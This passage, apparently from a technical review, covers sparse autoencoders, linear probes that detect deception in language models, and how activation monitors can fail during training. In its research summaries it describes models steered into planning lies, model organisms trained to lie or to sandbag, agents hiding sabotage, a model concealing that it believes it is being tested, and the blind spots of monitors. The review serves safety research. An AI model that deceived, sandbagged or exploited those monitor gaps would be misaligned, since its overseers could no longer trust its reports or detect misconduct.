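A count of known and unknown numbers gives a lower limit. Each activation supplies N numbers. The unknowns are the M directions, with N numbers each, and the k strengths behind each activation. Without noise, recovery therefore needs NP to be at least NM + kP, or

P ≥ MN/(N − k).

For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions with 50 active at a time, this is about 1.01 million activations, barely more than one per concept. Each concept appears in about 50 of them on average.

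*Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) calculates, using the replica method, that this many activations are also enough if the learner makes the best possible use of them. An older guarantee required more than (k + 1) × (M choose k) activations, which is about 3 × 10²⁴ for M = 1,000 concepts with k = 10 active. For the same concepts in 100 dimensions, the new formula gives 1,111.

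Efficient algorithms need more. One of Sakata and Kabashima's examples corresponds to 1,000 concepts in 500 dimensions with 200 active:

| Recorded activations | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,667 | No method recovers the directions |
| 1,667 to 2,000 | The data determine the directions, but a learner that starts with no knowledge can stay there |
| 2,000 to 3,841 | The learner makes progress but can get stuck at partly correct directions |
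| More than 3,841 | Only the correct solution is left, so belief propagation should find it |

The last threshold rises with the number of active concepts and becomes infinite at about 317. Beyond that number, the algorithm stays stuck however much data it gets. Belief propagation starts to get stuck at the same number when the directions are known, so this is the hard region described in the previous section.

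Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2014) extended the calculation to noisy data in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*. Their equations track how close an efficient algorithm's estimate is to the truth after each step. They solved the equations twice, starting once from no knowledge and once from the right answer. If both runs end at the same accuracy, no method can beat the efficient algorithm. Otherwise, the algorithm may get stuck short of the best possible answer.

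These thresholds are conjectures. The calculations assume that concepts occur independently and that the learner knows how their strengths are distributed, and Kabashima and colleagues say that such assumptions probably don't hold in any realistic problem. The calculations also treat the entries of the reconstructed activations as jointly Gaussian across the copies, which is doubtful when the number of concepts grows in proportion to the width. *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021) makes a different assumption, about the singular values of the matrices that compare one copy with another, so the exact thresholds may change.

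A sparse autoencoder isn't given the distribution of strengths either. It is closer to the simpler method analysed in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2012), which is to look for the dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity. The number of activations that method needs also grows only in proportion to M, but it needs wider layers than the ideal learner does.

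### An experiment with known concepts

The main obstacle might be the way concepts occur together. It is not a shortage of data, if the theory is even roughly right. Levine notes that classical theorems guarantee a unique dictionary when the active concepts are exactly sparse and their combinations are well spread. Concepts in real text break the second condition, since a text that mentions a dog always mentions an animal. Levine therefore specified an experiment to test when a sparse autoencoder recovers such concepts and when it merges them. Plascencia (2026) reported the first results in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

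The experiment uses artificial activations, so the true concepts are known. There are 256 concepts with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each is present in one input in 32, at a strength between 1 and 2, so about eight are active at once. Some concepts form nested pairs, in which the child appears only when its parent does. The experiment tests every combination of eleven proportions of nested pairs, five values of λ and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512), for a total of 165 settings with 20 training runs each.

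The full protocol uses all 262,144 training activations for every update and is slow. Plascencia completed it for ten settings, a total of 200 runs. A faster version, which uses a random batch of 4,096 activations for each update, covered all 165 settings in another 3,300 runs.

Recovery meant that each of the 256 concepts had its own feature, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the feature and the concept's true direction. A merge was a feature that closely matched a mixture of two concepts. None of the 3,500 runs produced recovery or a merge, but 1,100 of them had only 128 features, too few to recover all 256 concepts.

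The reconstructions were still nearly perfect. In the full-protocol runs, the error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' squared length. But in these runs, an average of at most 3.6% of the concepts had a matching feature in any setting, and the highest figure in the runs that used less compute was 4.6%. At the value of λ that gave the closest alignment, the median cosine between a concept and its best feature was 0.73. About 115 features were active for each input in that setting, although only about six concepts were present. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

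An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding any concepts. For example, an autoencoder with two features pointing in opposite directions along each of 64 axes could reconstruct every activation exactly, with half of its 128 features active at a time. At the strongest penalty in the experiment, nearly half of the learned features were active.

The problem should have been solvable. According to the counting formula, 293 activations could be enough for eight active concepts. According to the formula in the last section, ℓ1 decoding with the true directions would need only about 22 of the 64 dimensions. Nesting can't fully explain the failure, because recovery also failed when the concepts were independent and had no nested pairs.

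Plascencia's checks count against short training and the choice of optimiser as explanations for the plateau. Doubling the length of training in the best-aligned setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, and the optimiser that needs less compute, which resembles normal practice, reached the same plateau. Other explanations remain possible. The concepts may be too crowded for this method, with four per dimension and eight active. The plain architecture also lacks later improvements, such as resetting features that never activate, and a cosine of 0.95 is a strict standard.

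The encoder may be the main problem. Like the probes in the last section, it reads each strength with one fixed linear map and a ReLU, instead of solving for the active concepts in each input. If the dictionary contained the true directions and the encoder read each concept along its own direction, interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.53, and a threshold at half the average strength would falsely report about 20 absent concepts per input. Training could then reduce these errors by moving the directions away from the true ones. Plascencia plans a comparison with a method that solves for the strengths of each input, which would test this explanation.

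The result covers one architecture, one set of random directions and one way of generating data. Researchers designed newer sparse autoencoders partly to avoid known faults of the ℓ1 penalty, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, but nobody has yet tested them with this protocol. In the only full-protocol comparison of dictionary sizes, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 features raised the share of matched concepts from 0.1% to 3.6%.

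### Absorption and hedging

Even when features roughly match concepts, two distortions can make them misleading. The first, absorption, affects nested concepts. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and that both have strength 1 in a text about a dog. Two separate features add 2 to the ℓ1 penalty, while a single feature along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation and adds only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dog feature that includes "animal", and the animal feature does not activate on texts about dogs. Someone who reads its label will think it detects all animals, but it detects only animals other than dogs. A feature for deception could similarly miss a common type of deception that has its own feature.

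Levine proved that the best dictionary for two nested concepts has this form when the strengths are solved for exactly. Plascencia's autoencoders never reached it, so training doesn't always find the theoretical optimum.

Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few features for concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose only one feature is available for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the three concepts' directions are at right angles, and every pet is either a dog or a cat, equally often. The direction with the smallest reconstruction error is then two parts "pet", one part "dog" and one part "cat". The feature responds to every pet, which matches its label, but pushing the model along its direction also pushes the model towards dogs and cats. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a similar mixture in a real dictionary of 4,096 features, where one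 feature responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers franchise.

### When only one dictionary fits

The first theorem in Peng and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which the true dictionary is the only efficient one. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most k concept directions, with no negative strengths. No weighted sum of up to 2k directions can come close to cancelling out. The inputs must include every combination of k concepts at widely varying strengths.

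Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size can reconstruct all the activations with at most k active features, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than k. A dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts can reconstruct all the activations only if it uses at least 2k active features on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves space when the tree and sidewalk appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

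Plascencia's dictionaries don't contradict this theorem. They used 12 to 28 times as many active features as there were active concepts, and the theorem doesn't rule out other dictionaries when that many features are active. The theorem also suggests a check for real dictionaries. If a reconstruction needs many more active features than the number of concepts one would expect in the text, the features may not be the model's own concepts.

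A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer features than there are concepts. It applies when, for any two concepts, each sometimes appears without the other, and when the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Under these conditions, a dictionary with m features recovers every concept whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all concepts ranked below the m-th in frequency.

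This guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−2), a dictionary a million times larger is guaranteed to recover about a thousand times as many concepts. If it is proportional to i^(−1.1), which is closer to the pattern for words, the larger dictionary is guaranteed to recover only about 3.5 times as many. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

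A third theorem extends the result to nested concepts and predicts that absorption should disappear in large enough dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one that responded to nearly all inputs starting with "a". With 2,048 features, this general feature responded to only 24% of inputs starting with "ab", and a more specific feature responded to most of the rest. With 131,072 features, the general feature again responded to 95% of them. The dip at intermediate sizes also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest one, which suggests that absorption can come from forcing the dictionary to be too sparse.

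Many features were also stable. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. However, a match required a cosine of only 0.7, a much looser standard than Plascencia's 0.95. Agreement between dictionaries is also weaker evidence than agreement with known concepts, because dictionaries trained in similar ways could contain the same errors.

### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

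In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could include concepts that had no feature.

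Many of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. These "dead" features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, so the largest had about 12 million live features. Some dead features may just be rare, since a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would usually not be active in a sample of that size.

Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. To learn what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they looked for features for 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and estimated how often each name appeared in the training text.

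A concept's frequency was a good predictor of whether it had its own feature. The chance rose with frequency along nearly the same curve for all three dictionaries, once the researchers adjusted for each dictionary's number of live features. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by that number, or roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

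The curve is gradual, not a phase transition, and has two possible causes. The autoencoders' training text was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a name that was rare in one was rare in both. The autoencoders may have had too few examples of a rare name to learn a feature for it, or the model may represent rare names less distinctly. The boroughs show at least that the model can learn a name for which the autoencoders have no feature.

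A combination of other features can also represent a concept. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A monitor that checks one feature at a time would miss such a concept, but a linear probe could still read it.

### Features related to deception

The features Templeton and colleagues found include some for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They identified the features by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly, many of which look like film dialogue or online discussions.

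They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. When they held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but the model normally claims that it has. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when they raised it to twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

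These experiments show that the features can influence what the model writes, but not that they are active whenever the model deceives someone or inactive when it is honest. Feature values of two or five times the maximum are also outside the model's normal range, so the effects may not reveal what the features do in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues gave no rates of missed lies or false alarms, and their test of a naturally occurring falsehood used a single prompt. They caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They describe the features as plausibly useful for safety but say they have not shown that any of them is.

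The internal-conflict feature illustrates an advantage of dictionaries over probes. Nobody had predicted that this concept would matter, so nobody would have collected the labelled examples that a probe needs.

### What a missing feature can mean

Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary for a feature that responds when the model intends to mislead an evaluator, and finds none. The simplest explanation is that the model lacks the concept, like a network in the toy model that has dropped a rare or unimportant one. A larger dictionary would not help then. Behaviour that depends on the concept counts against this explanation, as the list of boroughs did. So does a linear probe that succeeds on held-out examples and passes suitable controls, although the probe might be combining several related concepts.

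The dictionary may also be too small. Templeton and colleagues' curve gives a rough way to judge this. If the concept appears once in 100 million tokens and the dictionary has 12 million live features, a dedicated feature is unlikely even if the model represents the concept clearly. Training a new dictionary on text in which the concept is more common could distinguish this explanation from the first. If a feature then appears, the model already represented the concept, and the original autoencoder's training text contained too few examples of it.

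Training can also fail to find concepts that are in the activations, even with enough data and a large enough dictionary, as it did in Plascencia's experiment. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out. A better check would be to add artificial concepts with known directions to a model's real activations, at about the frequency of the concept in question, and count how many the autoencoder recovers. If it misses most of them, its failure to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

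## Deception probes: what has been measured on a safety-relevant concept

Deception may not fit the theory so far, which treats a concept as either present or absent and as having one direction wherever it occurs. Nobody has measured a capacity, in the theory's sense, for deception. Researchers instead measure how well a probe separates deceptive answers from honest ones, using either AUROC or the share of deceptive answers it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

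### A probe trained on one pair of instructions

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, their training examples were simple factual statements, for instance about the size of the blue whale, inserted as the model's answers. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe did not see the last five tokens, so the text it saw usually ended before it was clear whether the statement was true. Since the statement was the same in both cases, the probe could learn only from the effect of the instruction.

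The tests were more realistic, with the model concealing insider trading, deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, or playing a role that called for lying. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 96% of the lies in the role-playing test.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the published method. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the correction leaves it unchanged.

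The probe also flagged some honest answers, and later researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained the same kind of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

### When the kind of lie changes

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on general examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the probes two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

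| What the model lies about | General linear probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

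The probes in the last column also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about deception. Still, their scores on held-out examples show that each dataset contains a readable difference between lies and honest answers, which the general probe mostly did not detect.

An AUROC of 0.13 still indicates a signal, because reversing the scores would give 0.87. The probe had learned something whose relation to lying in this test is the opposite of its relation in the training data. That could be caution. In this test, a model lies by denying that it knows how to do something hazardous, which resembles an ordinary refusal, while the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge.

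Wrong labels probably lower the scores on the multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key behind the labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and its output conflicted with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If every conflict meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. But random labelling errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain such reversals as the general probe's score of 0.31.

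More elaborate readouts did not help much. Averaged over the four datasets and two depths, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.47, and a probe that also used products of activations had 0.42. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, sparse autoencoder features worked about as well as the raw activations. The choice of training examples looks like a larger problem than overlapping directions, since separating the directions with a sparse autoencoder should have helped more if overlap were the main obstacle.

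### Models trained to lie

In all but one of these tests, something in the prompt made the model lie. A model could also learn to lie during training, with nothing in the prompt to indicate it. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases. For prompted lies, they told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models could answer correctly. For trained lies, they built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One assumed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it answered that it did not know the user's gender.

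The table gives medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer, trained as in 2025 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
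| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The 2025-style probe still scored lies higher than honest answers about 75% of the time, but a threshold set on ordinary chat hardly separated them. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

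Hollinsworth and colleagues then got much better results on seven of these organism types and one of their own. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two with beliefs about gender, and 63% for the one that deliberately underperforms in maths. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts from the largest deception dataset yet collected for this purpose. In nearly all of these transcripts, the text or common knowledge was enough to show that a statement was false, whereas the hidden-goal tests had no such clue.

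Their method also reduces the differences between situations. After the model's answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert the reply "Yes" or "No". They score both replies with the probe and subtract one score from the other, which cancels much of what is specific to the conversation. But the model's answer to the added question can itself reveal deception. A baseline that used only the model's probabilities for the two replies had a median AUROC of 91.3% on the organisms, compared with 90.8% for the most complex probe, so reading the activations added little on this task.

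Probing added more in tests where agents had a hidden side task, such as sabotage. On SHADE-Arena, one set of these tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Each threshold was set on the test data, so a deployed monitor might not keep its false alarms at 1%.

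### One direction, several, or a correlate

The 2025 probe was trained on short factual statements and still detected concealed insider trading, which suggested that different lies share a direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues against a single direction. It trained probes with many different pairs of instructions, including pairs for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with only 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

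Across ten datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative gave 0.721, and choosing the best deception type for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test results. But when they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it was the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types gave strongly correlated scores, so they may detect much the same thing.

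Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted directions another way in *Caught in the Act*. They had models argue for right and wrong answers and trained a linear probe to tell the arguments apart. They then deleted the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in a 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 times in the larger ones, before accuracy fell to chance.

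This does not mean that the larger models have 100 kinds of deception, because several rounds could succeed even if there were only one direction. A probe fitted to limited data only approximates the best direction. If its cosine with the true difference between lies and honest answers is 0.9, deleting it leaves 44% of that difference's length for the next probe to detect. Topic, tone and confidence could let further rounds succeed whenever they differ between honest and deceptive arguments.

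Correlates of deception also explain some of the false alarms. In one example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. The original probe may have responded to the model departing from what its role required.

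*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth probes fitted only on cases where the model complied had an AUROC near zero on deceptive cases, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached 1.000. If a model always gives the correct answer in the training examples, a probe can't distinguish "this answer is true" from "this is the answer the model will give". When the model lies, it gives a false answer, so a probe that learned to predict the model's choice tends to score false answers above true ones. Probes could still read the truth in a model trained with rewards to answer falsely every time.

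The best-supported view is that many lies share some signal, but that a probe trained on narrow data mixes it with other differences between the honest and deceptive examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results fit this view. On most of the larger models, their simplest linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of their most complex probes, so the variety of the training data may have mattered more than the shape of the decision boundary. But their follow-up question turns every deception into the same short denial, and false denials could share a direction even if concealment, exaggeration and fabrication do not.

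### What should count as deception

A probe can only be as good as its labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. They contrast a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. The dog misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door.

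It can be hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or has only learned a habit that misleads. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording without representing why. A strategic-deception probe should respond only in the first case.

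A model prompted to play a dishonest character may be following instructions in a fiction, without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues make labelling easier by detecting only statements that the model believes to be false, but this leaves out misleading statements that are true. If the loan summaries contained only true statements, the probe would have nothing to detect.

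It is still hard to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, and they might omit the lies that matter most. Models' own reports are not always reliable either. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the 2025 experiment, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on about 20% of the questions about them.

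How well a probe detects a false denial can depend on whether the model believes the denial. Cooney and colleagues found that the organism that underperforms in maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe barely detected its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism does not necessarily believe it has this goal when merely asked about it. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. Another organism promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users, at a 2% false-alarm rate in both cases.

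Both organisms have the goal in their weights all the time, but a probe of the activations can detect it only when something in the conversation makes it active. An auditor who asks a model about hidden goals in the wrong context could get a false denial that the probe does not flag. Researchers could also excuse the probe's failures. If they took every missed lie as a sign that the model had not believed it was lying, no missed lie could count against the probe. They need evidence from other sources about what the model believes, as Hollinsworth and colleagues had here.

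### Which of the theoretical limits researchers have tested

The earlier calculations suggest four limits on a deception probe:

- **Examples and width.** Perfect training accuracy is no evidence that a probe has found deception if there are fewer examples than dimensions.
- **Margin.** The gap between lies and honest answers has to exceed the gap for shuffled labels.
- **Active concepts.** A threshold set on simple chats may cause more errors on inputs with more active concepts.
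- **Frequency in training.** Deception may have a weak direction, or none, if it was rare and mattered little to the training loss.

The experiments above directly tested only one of these, the effect of the number of examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the largest number. This shows that more examples help a probe transfer to new situations, but it does not test Cover's threshold, which concerns random labels. None of these studies compared margins with those for shuffled labels, counted the active concepts or varied how often deception appeared in a model's training data.

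Cooney and colleagues, Boxo and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues all found that probes tend to work better on larger or more capable models. This is indirect evidence about interference, because larger models usually have wider layers, which should reduce it. But larger models also have more accurate beliefs and follow instructions to lie more consistently. In Boxo and colleagues' experiment, probes reached 70–80% accuracy on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters and over 90% on reasoning versions. A reasoning version has the same width as the model it came from, so width can't be the whole explanation.

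### Why rare deception produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 1% of the transcripts it flags are deceptive.

Such a probe can still be useful as a filter. Reviewers would read about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million and still find 95% of the deceptive ones. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 deceptive transcripts and 100 honest ones if its errors were independent of the first probe's. But the errors might be correlated. If both checks respond to fiction, the second would repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

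For half of the alarms to be correct after a single check, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A few hundred honest answers can't establish a rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest transcripts, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. Those transcripts must also resemble real use, because a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat may flag a much larger share of fiction, role-play or marketing copy.

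False alarms are a bigger problem when a probe monitors an agent, because each step can cause one. If the false-positive rate were 1% per step and errors were independent, an honest run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments, but they recommend using probes to monitor any potentially risky model.

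### Activation monitors in production

Companies have reasons to use activation monitors despite these errors. Probes cost less to run because they reuse activations that the model has already computed, while a text monitor has to run another language model. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

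Some of these monitors target narrower concepts than deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Others don't need a concept chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

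According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

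## Abrupt changes in training: when a monitor could stop working

A company that monitors a model's activations usually keeps training the model, and every update changes the activations a little. If a concept's representation changed abruptly, the monitor could stop working and the company could keep relying on it until the next test. The critical quantity here is an amount of training rather than a capacity. It is the number of examples or steps at which a network changes what it represents.

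### Jumps, steep slopes and misleading scores

A sudden change in a graph may be a phase transition, a steep but smooth change, or an artefact of the score being plotted. Phase transitions become sharper as the system grows, so researchers can test for one by repeating the experiment with wider networks and checking whether the change takes up a smaller share of training. If the share stays the same, the change is steep but smooth.

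The argument about artefacts began with large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an all-or-nothing score such as exact match can jump while the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly. For example, if an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%.

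*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) counters that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the right option can rise steadily while the model still can't tell it from the wrong ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the conclusion of Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the idea that emergent abilities disappear under a different metric, and points to discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic.

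Monitors have the same problem with metrics. Suppose a probe's scores for lies and for honest answers both follow bell curves of equal width, and training slowly pushes the two curves together:

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |

The gap shrinks steadily, but the detection rate collapses. The collapse is real, not an artefact, because the monitor does miss more lies. The gap is still the better quantity for an operator to track, since it starts to fall before the detection rate drops much.

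Some abrupt changes show up in smooth measures too. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. The benefit, measured as a difference in loss, rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Loss is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain the change. At the same time, the models formed induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

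### A solvable switch from position to meaning

To prove that a transition is sharp, theorists need a model they can solve in the limit of infinite size. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed such a model in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. It is a single attention layer that can mix tokens by their position or by their meaning.

In their worked example, each sentence has two tokens, and each token is a random list of N numbers. Let x be the 2 × N matrix with one token per row. A "teacher" with fixed weights produces the correct output:

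y = [(1 − ω) softmax(x q\* q\*ᵀ xᵀ / N) + ωA] x.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights mix the two tokens. The vector q\* determines which aspects of the tokens' content matter. The fixed matrix A mixes the tokens by position alone, replacing each token with 60% of itself plus 40% of the other. The number ω sets how much of the task depends on position, and was 0.3 in the example.

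A "student" has to learn the task from P sentences. Its output is

ŷ = softmax((x + p) q qᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / N)(x + p),

where p marks position by adding 1 to every entry of the first token and subtracting 1 from every entry of the second. Training adjusts only the vector q, to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the length of q.

Two order parameters describe what the student has learned:

θ = σ²(q·q\*)/N and m = (q·p₁)/N.

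Here σ² is the variance of the token entries and p₁ is the position marker of the first token. A positive θ means the student has partly found the direction the teacher uses for meaning, and a positive m means it relies on position. Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training loss, one with m > 0 and θ = 0 and the other with θ > 0 and m = 0.

With few examples per dimension (small P/N), the positional solution has the lower training loss. The two losses are equal at a critical value of P/N, and above it the semantic solution has the lower loss. Both order parameters of the lowest-loss solution therefore jump at this threshold. The threshold generally rises with ω, because the role of meaning is harder to detect when the task depends more on position.

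By a rough count, the critical number of examples should grow in proportion to N. The student knows the tokens, so it learns only the two free numbers in the teacher's 2 × 2 mixing matrix from each output, while q\* has N unknown entries. The position markers, by contrast, are the same in every sentence.

As in the toy model of superposition, the lowest loss changes only in slope at the threshold. A plot of the training loss would show no jump, although the mechanism had changed completely, but the error on new sentences drops noticeably. Below the threshold, attention does worse than a simple linear layer that can use only position, and it overtakes that layer at the threshold or somewhere above it.

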